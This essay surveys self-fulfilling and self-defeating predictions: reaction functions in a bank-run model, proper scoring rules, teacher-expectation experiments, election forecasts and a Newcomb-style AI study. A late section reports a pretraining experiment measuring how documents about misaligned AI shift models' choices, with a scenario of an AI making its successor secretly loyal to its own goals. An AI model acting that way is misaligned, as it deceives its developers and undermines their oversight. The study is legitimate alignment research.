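# Self-fulfilling predictions and beliefs whose accuracy depends on the belief itself

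## Beliefs and forecasts that change what they are about

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the event it predicts. The name comes from 1940s sociology. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. Predictions can also make themselves false, as when drivers hear that a road is clear, switch to it and fill it. Some beliefs affect their own truth even if nobody else knows about them. A climber facing a wide gap, for instance, jumps better if she expects to make it across. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied these effects, often under different names.

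When a belief can change the facts it is about, there may be several different beliefs that would each be true if someone held it. Ordinarily the facts don't depend on what people believe about them, so there is only one right answer. Many philosophers say that belief aims at truth, but it is not obvious what that aim requires of a person who would be right whichever of several things they believed.

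### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

A toy case from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, makes the problem exact. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the published probability of a run, the probability that a run then happens is

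f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The rule f is the *reaction function*. It takes a believed or announced probability of the event and gives the event's actual probability after the belief is formed or the announcement is made. This curve is invented, not estimated from real banks.

The *chance* of an event is its objective probability, whatever anyone believes it to be. A person's *credence* is their degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. On the reading above, f(p) is a chance. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly treat it as the forecaster's own credence after the forecast is released, which equals the chance if the forecaster knows how readers will react.

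| Published forecast | Chance of a run once it is out |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the three brackets in the formula is zero, so the subtracted term is zero and f(p) = p. Each of these is a *self-consistent forecast*, one that is still right after the forecaster has made it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f, and a continuous reaction function always has at least one. If the newspaper prints any other number, readers' responses will make it wrong, though on this curve never by much more than eight points.

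Suppose the newspaper repeatedly measures the chance that results from its forecast and prints that as its next forecast. Starting from 50%, it prints 47.6%, then 44.6%, then 41.0%, and continues down to 10%. Starting from 70%, it prints 71.8%, 73.8%, 75.9%, and continues up to 90%. If it started at exactly 60% it would stay there, but any small error would move later forecasts further away. A self-consistent forecast is *stable* if repeated revision returns to it after a small disturbance, and *unstable* if revision moves away. It is stable where the slope of f is between −1 and 1, because small errors then shrink from one round to the next. The slope is 0.4 at the 10% forecast and 0.64 at the 90% forecast, so both are stable. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so an error of one point grows to more than 1.2 points in the next round.

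A printed forecast of 60% is exactly as accurate as one of 10% or 90%, but it is very hard to reach by correcting mistakes. Stability does not settle which forecast to print, because 10% and 90% are both stable. The depositors would much prefer one of them, but an editor who cared only about being right would so far have no reason to share that preference.

### What counts as self-fulfilling

A belief or forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it makes the thing believed or forecast more likely than it would otherwise have been, and *self-defeating* if it makes that thing less likely. Both definitions depend on the chance of a run had the newspaper printed nothing, which the reaction function does not include.

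Suppose the chance of a run without a forecast is 10%. A printed forecast of 90% raises that chance to 90%, so it is both self-fulfilling and self-consistent. A printed forecast of 50% raises the chance to 47.6%, so it is also self-fulfilling, although slightly wrong. A printed forecast of 10% is self-consistent but changes nothing. If the town is already nervous and the chance without a forecast is 50%, the same 10% forecast calms people down and fulfils the expectation of a quiet week.

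The standard example of a self-defeating forecast concerns wheat. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes it from the philosopher Roger Buck, who used it in 1963. An economist predicts a glut and a sharp fall in the price, growers believe the forecast and put their land to other uses, and the glut never comes. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of a glut is 80% if the economist says nothing and 0.8 − 0.6p if the economist announces a probability of p. Announcing 80% lowers the chance to 32%, so the forecast is wrong. Announcing 50% lowers it to 50%, so that forecast is accurate, but it is still self-defeating because it made a glut less likely. A self-defeating forecast therefore need not be false, and a self-consistent one need not be self-fulfilling.

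Some of the literature calls a forecast "self-fulfilling" even when it does not influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues use the term for every fixed point. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), which concerns models that guide treatment, counts a model as "trivially self-fulfilling" even in cases where its use leaves outcomes unchanged. On either usage, a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow qualifies, because it is still right after someone has made it. A reader who assumes the everyday sense of the word will see causal influence where these papers assert none. The test for such influence is to ask what would have happened without the forecast. The sun would still have risen, but a great deal might have been different for the bank.

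That test is defined in terms of probability, rather than an outcome that flips from false to true, following Kopec (2011), *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*. This suits cases like the bank, where a forecast may shift the probability of a run by twenty percentage points even if nobody can say that it caused a particular run.

Harel objects to all counterfactual tests, arguing that scientists cannot measure what would have happened, and proposes comparing one theory's predictions over time instead. On this test, a theory of wheat prices is self-defeating relative to growers if it forecast well before they came to believe it and badly afterwards, and their reaction accounts for the failure. This is a useful check for economists, but I doubt it removes the difficulty, since something else may have changed between the two periods. To rule that out, Harel has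 to require that the growers' reaction was causally sufficient for the failure, which nobody can determine from the price record either. In some settings, researchers can do better by assigning expectations at random and using an untreated group to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

The test is harder to apply to a bank that a rumour destroys on Wednesday but that bad loans would have destroyed by Friday anyway. The rumour caused the failure, but it made no difference to whether the bank failed that week. The philosophical article *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* calls such a prophecy "operative" and counts it as self-fulfilling, alongside the "transformative" kind that changes whether the event happens at all. It compares the operative kind to a careless bonfire, which still causes a forest fire even if lightning was about to start one. That seems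 right for assigning blame, but it is more useful for someone deciding what to forecast to know what difference each forecast would make, which the definitions above track.

### Merton's false beginnings

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which defines it more narrowly than modern usage does, as "in the beginning, a *false* definition of the situation" that provokes behaviour which then makes it true. Merton's central example is a parable about the Last National Bank, a flourishing institution in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency brings its depositors to the counters on a Wednesday. The bank is solvent and would have survived for years, but the run makes the rumour true by the end of the next day. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit astronomers' predictions do not affect.

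The initial falsehood matters to the argument because Merton's real subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions because they believed black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many black workers had little choice but to take work from employers facing strikes. The belief then fit the facts, and the unionists took the strikebreaking as proof that they had been right all along. Where unions admitted black workers, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Merton mentions self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy".

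Later writers have loosened the definition. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaces "false" with "false or arbitrary", because in some cases there is no prior fact for the belief to get wrong. For example, police who expect violence charge an unruly crowd, and the crowd fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, but it can still be true that it would have gone home if the police had held off. Biggs does require that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected reality, when it helped to create it. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where every driver knows that the practice depends on what other drivers expect. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* drops the requirement that the belief be false at first, and does not require that anyone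 publish the prediction. It requires only that somebody rely on the prediction and that the outcome come about because of how they did so.

The problem about accuracy requires the broader usage. A forecaster who knows the bank's reaction function and prints 90% never believes anything false, since the chance of a run is 90% from the moment the paper is out, and the forecaster knew beforehand that it would be. This forecaster therefore doesn't make Merton's mistake or have the kind of misunderstanding that Biggs requires. If printing 90% is wrong, it must be wrong for some reason other than error.

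### Held, announced, or merely a sign

Truth can depend on belief by quite different routes, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

Some beliefs affect what they are about simply by being held, so a person cannot adopt them without also getting their effects. The climber's confidence steadies the jump whether or not anyone else knows about it. Merton gives the example of a student so convinced of failing an exam that worry takes up the time for study. Placebo pain relief is another example when it comes from the patient's expectation.

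Other predictions affect events by being announced, so the forecaster's private opinion is irrelevant. A newspaper that prints a 90% chance of a bank failure frightens depositors just as much if its editor privately thinks the chance is 10%. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) credit the economists Grunberg and Modigliani with distinguishing private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. The audience doesn't have to be human or believe anything. When a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the platform displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

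It may be hard to tell in advance whether announcing a forecast will make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as public odds. It predicts that published odds will make the favourite less likely to win when victory looks so inevitable that the favourite's supporters stay at home or the other side is motivated to act. It leaves open how large any such effect is, because donors and journalists respond to polls and much else at the same time.

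A bank run combines the two routes. In Biggs's account, one depositor comes to believe that the bank is insolvent and withdraws. A second sees the withdrawal, comes to believe the same, and also withdraws, so a third now has two withdrawals to go on. Each depositor's belief leads to a withdrawal that anyone in the queue can see, so the belief can spread without anyone publishing it.

Finally, a belief may be evidence of a fact without causing it. Suppose that gloom about one's prospects is an early symptom of the severe form of an illness. Gloomy patients die more often, so a doctor who learns that a patient expects to die should raise the estimated risk, but cheering the patient up would not help. The reaction function slopes upward if it means the chance of death among patients who believe p, but it is flat if it means the chance of death if something *made* this patient believe p. For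 the climber and the newspaper, it slopes on both readings. Much ordinary knowledge resembles the illness case. For example, a competent teacher's high opinion of a student is a sign of talent that was already there. There is a dispute about which reading a person should use when choosing what to believe, and the answer changes what accuracy seems to recommend.

### Scoring a forecaster who has no influence

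A *scoring rule* measures the accuracy of a forecast by turning the forecast and the outcome into a number, with higher numbers for better forecasts. The obvious rule, which gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened, is a bad one because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 60% in a run expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points from reporting 60%, but 0.6 points from reporting 100%.

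A *proper* scoring rule is one under which honest reporting is best, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Write p for the list of reported probabilities, one for each possible outcome, q for the list of probabilities the forecaster actually believes, and S(p, q) for the score the forecaster expects. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if honesty wins outright, so that any report other than q does worse. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is strictly proper. So is the quadratic score,

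S(p, q) = 2p·q − |p|²,

where p·q means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and |p|² means the sum of the squares of the reported probabilities.

Take a bank whose depositors never read the newspaper, with a 60% chance of a run. Then q is (0.6, 0.4). A forecaster who reports 60% scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.52 = 0.68 if the run happens and 2 × 0.4 − 0.52 = 0.28 if it does not, which averages out at 0.52. Other reports do worse:

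| Reported chance of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

This holds for any probabilities, because the quadratic score equals |q|² − |p − q|². The report p appears only in the second term, the squared distance between what the forecaster reports and what the forecaster believes, which is smallest, at zero, when the two agree. The term |q|² is larger the closer the chances are to 0 or 1, so forecasters of near-certain events score better than forecasters of coin tosses, but forecasters with no influence over the event cannot change that term.

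The proof assumes that q stays fixed as the report p varies. If a newspaper's readers react to its forecast, q is f(p), so p appears in both terms. A forecaster can then gain by pushing the bank towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

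## How far expectations change outcomes: the experiments

Two different forecasts of the same event can both be accurate only if the event's probability changes by as much as the forecast does. In the bank example, when the newspaper raises its forecast of a run from 10% to 90%, the chance of a run also rises from 10% to 90%. The reaction function therefore has an average slope of 1 between those points, as it does between any two self-consistent forecasts. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, raising the forecast by ten points always raises the probability by less than ten points, and there is only one self-consistent forecast. The problem in the bank example therefore arises only if expectations have a large effect on outcomes, and psychologists have argued about the size of that effect for almost sixty years.

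### Pupils whose names came from a lottery

The best-known experiment began in an American elementary school in 1965. Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, gave the pupils an ordinary intelligence test under an invented name, the Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition. They told the teachers that the test identified children who were about to improve quickly, and named about a fifth of the pupils. They had drawn the names at random, so any later difference between the named children and the rest should come from chance or what the teachers believed.

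Rosenthal and Jacobson, in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), reported that the named children gained 12.2 IQ points over the school year and the others 8.4. They put the odds of such a gap arising by chance at about 2 in 100. The results differed greatly by age:

| Grade | Named children | Their average gain | Other children | Their average gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 48 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
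| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 47 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 40 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 49 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 26 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 45 | 10.7 | −0.7 |

Most of the effect came from 19 children in the first two grades. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* lists some likely ways a teacher's expectations could affect pupils. Pupils may sense what the teacher thinks and react to it, or adjust their own expectations to match. The teacher may also shift time and attention from some pupils to others.

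Critics attacked the measurements. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) recounts the psychologist Robert Thorndike's objection that a young child's score on a written test depends heavily on willingness to try the questions. The youngest children's first scores were also unexpectedly low and erratic. Rosenthal and Jacobson's figures for the children who had not been singled out support this objection. In the first two grades, those children gained 27 points in a year in reasoning IQ, one of the test's two sub-scores. Ordinary pupils do not become that much cleverer in a year, so the test was probably measuring something else. That makes it hard to interpret the extra 12.7 points gained on the same scale by the children who had been singled out. Thorndike also noted that the teachers gave the final test themselves and might have coached the children they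 favoured.

Rosenthal soon repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two middle-class schools in the Midwest, and a footnote in the 1968 report gives the early results. The named children had no advantage in total IQ. In reasoning IQ, named boys gained over 16 points, compared with less than 9 for other boys. Named girls gained just over 5 points, compared with about 15 for other girls, although girls had benefited in the original experiment. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) cites a count in Jussim and Harber (2005), *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, which found that only slightly more than a third of the replications showed the effect.

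Raudenbush found a pattern in these mixed results. He collected 18 experiments on IQ and expressed each result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation of the untreated group's scores. IQ tests usually have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a d of 0.1 is about a point and a half. The average was 0.11, but it depended on how long the teachers had known their pupils before the researchers gave them the false information:

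| Weeks of prior contact | Experiments | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

Prior contact between teachers and children accounted for more than half of the variation between experiments, probably because teachers who already knew the children did not believe the researchers. In one experiment that started after months of teaching, 61% of the teachers later said they had not expected the children to improve. An experiment that fails to change a belief cannot show what the changed belief would have done, so the eight null results at the bottom of the table are weak evidence against self-fulfilling expectations. They do show that it is hard to give teachers false expectations of children they already know.

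Raudenbush also tested Thorndike's suspicion about coaching. Among experiments with two weeks of contact or less, the effect was 0.34 when testers knew which children the researchers had named, and still 0.21 when they did not. But the one experiment that randomly varied whether testers knew found an effect of 0.85 when they did and 0.19 when they did not, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. Caution is also warranted because larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, and when Raudenbush weighted the 18 experiments by size, the combined result was no longer distinguishable from zero. Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to deceive them more thoroughly, for instance by falsifying past grades as well as test scores. This evidence makes an effect of about 5 IQ points from a teacher's first impression plausible, but the estimate comes from only four experiments.

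### When a good judge looks like a prophet

Outside experiments, teachers' expectations predict pupils' results much better than these figures would suggest, but most of that accuracy need not come from expectations influencing results. Suppose a teacher expects Ana to score 80 and Ben to score 60, and they do. They might have got those marks whatever the teacher expected, in which case the teacher judged them well. Or each might have scored 70 under a teacher with no expectations, and this teacher's expectations caused the difference. The expectations are accurate in both cases but self-fulfilling only in the second.

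Researchers who cannot assign expectations at random usually compare pupils who had the same marks the year before. Suppose Ana and Ben both scored 70 last year, the teacher expects more of Ana, and she pulls ahead. The teacher's expectation may have helped her, or the teacher may have noticed that she has started reading at home, which last year's mark does not show. The association that remains after adjusting for earlier marks therefore mixes foresight with influence, and probably overstates the influence. Learning & the Brain's *The Pygmalion Effect* reports that, in a review by Wang and colleagues, 40% of studies of academic results did not adjust for the pupils' starting level at all. Judging a medical prediction model only by how often it is right also fails to separate foresight from influence.

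After reviewing 35 years of this research, Jussim and Harber concluded that teachers' expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they fulfil themselves. They put typical self-fulfilling effects at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, and found that the effects are more likely to fade over time than to build up. A reaction function with a gentle slope would produce this fading. If a false expectation moves a pupil only a fifth of the way towards it, the teacher sees the child fall short and revises the expectation.

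The effect of teachers' expectations could well be small in the average classroom and large in a few. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, calls the effects "typically small but occasionally large", and Jussim and Harber thought that powerful effects might occur among pupils from stigmatised groups. Rubie-Davies and Hattie (2025), in *The powerful impact of teacher expectations*, report a difference of d = 0.92 between teachers who readily accepted stereotypes about pupils and teachers who did not, with the biased teachers doing harm. That is eight times Raudenbush's average, but the two figures measure different things. Their paper is a narrative review, not a meta-analysis, and it draws on the work of only three researchers who had studied such beliefs systematically. Researchers also cannot assign prejudice to teachers at random, so the biased teachers may have been worse at their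 jobs in other ways.

### Confidence and performance

A teacher's belief can affect a student only through the teacher's behaviour, but people's beliefs about themselves can affect their own performance more directly. Psychologists call a person's belief in their own ability to do something *self-efficacy*, and hundreds of studies have found that people with more of it perform better. Part of the reason must be that people who are good at something are confident because they have succeeded before, and the same skill makes them succeed again. Confidence would then predict success even if it contributed nothing to it, just as a patient's gloom may be a sign of severe illness.

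In *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001) proposed that this reverse causation explains the correlation across people. They also predicted that greater confidence could make the same person do worse next time. They reasoned from control theory, in which effort depends on the gap between where people think they are and where they want to be, so people who think they have nearly reached their goal ease off.

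In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) raised the confidence of 43 out of 87 students playing Mastermind, a game in which a player works out a hidden pattern from feedback on each guess. According to LearnLab's *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy*, the experimenters rigged the first few puzzles so that the solution matched whatever the player guessed. The students with this false record of success did worse on the next trial, so their confidence was self-defeating. When higher confidence lowers performance in this way, a student has only one accurate expectation, because a reaction function that slopes downward crosses the line f(p) = p only once.

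A reply, *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, cited nine meta-analyses that linked confidence to better performance. To the extent that these pooled correlations between people, they do not answer the objection, because the same correlations would appear if good performance raised confidence. The reply also cited evidence from other methods, and the dispute has continued. Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment comparing different people and again found that self-efficacy lowered motivation and the quality of the work. But the more confident participants took on more tasks, apparently because they spent less effort on each. Whether confidence helped therefore depends on whether performance is measured by the number of tasks or the quality of the work.

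Raising people's expectations of a particular result tests more directly whether such expectations come true. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) gave online volunteers a short practice test in guessing strangers' ages from photographs. They then told each volunteer, at random, that the practice results pointed to a score of either 70% or 30% on the real test. The 102 volunteers largely believed this, with the high group expecting to get 66% right on average and the low group 44%. Their actual scores were 42.7% and 39.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. A separate group of 48 people, who knew the feedback was random and had money at stake on their answers, predicted that the high group would score 61% and the low group 47%.

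Mathematics seemed more likely to reward effort, so the researchers repeated the study with a maths test, first on 203 online volunteers and then in person with students at Berkeley. All the figures below are percentage-point differences between the optimistic and pessimistic groups.

| Test | Difference in the score they expected | Difference that onlookers predicted | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
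| Guessing ages | 21.9 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| Maths, online | 21.9 | 12.4 | 1.3 |
| Maths, in person | 13.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |

Dividing the last column by the first gives rough slopes of 0.15, 0.06 and 0.03 for the reaction function. Allowing for sampling error, the slopes in the two online experiments could be as high as about 0.4, still far below 1. So on tests like these, each person has only one expectation that would come true, and it is close to the score they would have got anyway.

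The onlookers' mistake is understandable, because optimistic people often do perform better in ordinary life. In the last experiment, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people weighed several clues to someone's score. They greatly overrated optimism but judged the importance of the other clues quite well, so the mistake did not arise simply because the experiment drew their attention to optimism.

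However, a timed test of ten questions leaves little room for effort. In a further experiment, Tenney and colleagues found that optimism did make people persist longer, so it may matter more for outcomes that depend on persistence, such as finding a job. These experiments also do not show whether optimism helps someone like William James's climber, who has one leap to make and could fail by hesitating.

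Patients often feel better after taking a sugar pill, but many would have recovered anyway, especially if they went to the doctor when their symptoms were at their worst. Comparing a drug with a placebo therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement on the placebo comes from expectation. Measuring that requires a third group of patients who receive no treatment, and even then some patients given the placebo may report less pain out of politeness to the doctor.

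### Election odds and turnout

A published forecast can reach millions of people, so even a slight effect on each of them might matter. American news organisations increasingly report a candidate's probability of winning, which looks much more decisive than the polls behind it. If a poll average puts a candidate on 52% of the vote with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate is only one standard error above 50%, which newspapers used to call a statistical tie. Gelman (2020) points out in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* that the same figures give an 84% chance of winning.

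In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people interpret forecasts of vote share and of the chance of winning. They showed 4,151 members of a national survey panel a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. When the forecast gave the candidate 55% of the vote, people expected a 56.5% share on average. When it gave the equivalent 87% chance of winning, they expected 64.6%, a landslide. Almost 9% of those who saw only a probability gave that number as their expected vote share.

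The researchers had 1,171 people play a voting game with real money. In each of five rounds, a player belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote, which raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a probability of victory, both randomly generated. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 points (95% interval 3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points from 50%. The researchers detected no effect of the vote share.

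A fall in turnout does not by itself change who wins. Suppose that 52% of the electorate prefers the favourite and 70% of each side would normally vote. If a forecast cuts turnout to 63% on both sides, the favourite still wins by 52 to 48. If it cuts turnout only among the favourite's supporters, the favourite narrowly loses and the forecast is self-defeating. In the voting game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that being ahead and being behind had different effects. They based their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 on two other findings. In the survey, probabilities raised people's certainty more when their preferred candidate was ahead, and the websites that published such forecasts had mostly left-leaning readers. An effect on the result is therefore possible, but nobody has measured one.

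*Projecting Confidence* provoked a public argument. The forecaster Nate Silver said it showed people to be underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman could not find the basis for this claim, but the survey provides one. People who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at only 70% when asked. Apparently they gave the forecast too little weight as a probability but still expected too large a victory. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, reported no significant effect on intention to vote among 854 participants. One of the *Projecting Confidence* researchers replied that questions about intention are useless for this purpose, because 93% of people in their own survey said they would vote whatever they had read. Voting in the study's game cost money, so it was a better measure, though paying a dollar in an online game is a poor substitute for queuing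 for an hour to vote.

Urminsky also noticed that a probability misleads people little in a close race, where a few absent voters could change the result, because it looks much like a vote share. It misleads them more in a lopsided race, but a huge number of voters would have to stay at home to change the result. Gelman concluded that he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

Evidence from real elections is suggestive but concerns somewhat different information. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls reveal how others have already voted, so they leave much less doubt than a forecast. Westwood and colleagues also describe how the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts on the night of the 2018 congressional elections and briefly gave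 the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. During the same period, betting odds on a Republican victory rose above 50% and yields on US government bonds jumped slightly. Some traders may have misread the same counts themselves. If they were following the website, its forecast affected betting odds and bond yields, but there is no sign that it affected the election.

### Playing against an AI that predicts you

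People may act differently when they are the subject of a prediction, even if they never learn what was predicted. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. Participants can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The AI makes its prediction before the participant chooses, so the choice can't change what is in the boxes.

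Taking both boxes pays a dollar more, whatever is in Box B. People who take only Box B give up that dollar, usually because they think the AI will have foreseen their choice and filled the box. They treat their choice as a sign of something it cannot cause. There was no real prediction, and the researchers chose the "AI's" prediction in advance.

In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only Box B, giving up the dollar, when they believed an AI had filled it, compared with 26% when a random wheel had done so. In a second study of 601 people, the figures were 45% and 15%. Letting participants chat with a language model that claimed to be profiling them made no difference. Across both studies, the label "AI" multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). A third study described everyday situations to 303 people, such as whether to turn down a second job interview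 when the first employer has already tried to predict that choice. About 27% made the equivalent of the Box B choice when an AI was predicting, 37% when a human expert was, and 11% when nobody was, so the effect is not special to computers.

Taking only Box B is hard to justify even for people who treat their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. Participants in the second study thought, on average, that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. If it were equally accurate about both choices, those who took only Box B could expect 0.62 × $3 = $1.86, while those who took both boxes could expect $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. Taking one box has the better expected payoff only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Some participants probably thought it was, but those who took one box estimated its accuracy to be about the same as those who took both did.

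The fourth study bears most directly on self-fulfilling predictions. Its 201 participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI predicted one box every time for about half of them and two boxes every time for the rest. Although the predictions did not depend on the participant, their accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. All of the improvement came from the two-box prediction group, where more and more participants took both boxes, until only 30.6% were still taking one. Behaviour in the other group stayed level.

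Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their result shows that a predictor's record can improve when only the people have changed, though an observer might well conclude that the AI was learning. Trial and error is a simpler explanation for the change in people's behavior. Participants in the two-box group found Box B empty in every round, which would have taught them to take the sure dollar even if they gave no thought to the AI.

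It is also unclear whether the predictions made two-boxing more likely. In the last round, 69% of that group took both boxes, compared with 85% of people in the second study when a random generator filled the box. The constant prediction of two boxes may therefore have made two-boxing less common than no prediction would have, even as the prediction became more accurate from round to round. The comparison is rough because the people with the random generator played only once. A group that played five rounds against a random generator would have settled the question.

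### What language models learn from text about AI

Predictions about AI may affect AI systems because developers train language models on text that includes those predictions. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. This writing includes novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on it will learn to behave like the AI systems in the text. If so, people who warn about *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues goals that conflict with what its developers intended, could help to produce it.

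Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus a large set of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

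They had written the artificial documents to match 2,671 of these questions, averaging well over two thousand documents per question. They held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect would carry over to unfamiliar situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
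| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added bad examples had little effect, raising misaligned choices by six points on questions that closely resembled the documents and not at all on the rest. The good examples had a very large effect on both sets of questions. The second row is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does harm, since removing it lowered the rate by 14 to 18 points. However, the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so this does not establish that the warnings were responsible. The artificial documents were mostly stories and reports of what an AI system did, and a research paper arguing that AI might deceive people may affect a model differently.

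The tests have other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, because a single run is expensive, so some of the differences may be chance variation between runs. The models were far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and picking one of two written options is very different from carrying out a deception over many steps. The good examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

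Before releasing a pretrained model, companies train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same *post-training*. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included good examples. The model with bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Timing seems to matter, because the harm could survive post-training when they added bad examples only towards the end of pretraining. Good examples also worked when added late. The rate of misaligned choices after post-training was 13.2% when good examples were spread throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when a tenth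 as many were added at the very end.

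## Can a public forecast that alters events still be correct?

If a published forecast defeats itself, the forecaster can publish a new figure that allows for the public's reaction, but the public will react to that figure too, which calls for another correction, and so on without end. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false.

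The philosopher Karl Popper later called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, Oedipus's parents abandon him because of a prophecy that he will kill his father, and so he doesn't recognise his father when they meet, and kills him. Because the prophecy came true, the Oedipus effect alone does not show that public predictions must fail. Morgenstern's regress is the more serious argument, because each time the forecaster adjusts the forecast for the public's reaction, the public seems able to react again.

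### Solving for the reaction

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered the argument in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. They pointed out that a forecaster who knows how people will react only needs to find a forecast p with f(p) = p, rather than work through the corrections one at a time.

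Such a forecast exists whenever f is continuous, that is, has no sudden jumps. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which a forecast of p turns out to be too low. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high, so g(0) ≥ 0, and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so g(1) ≤ 0. Since g is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, where f(p) = p.

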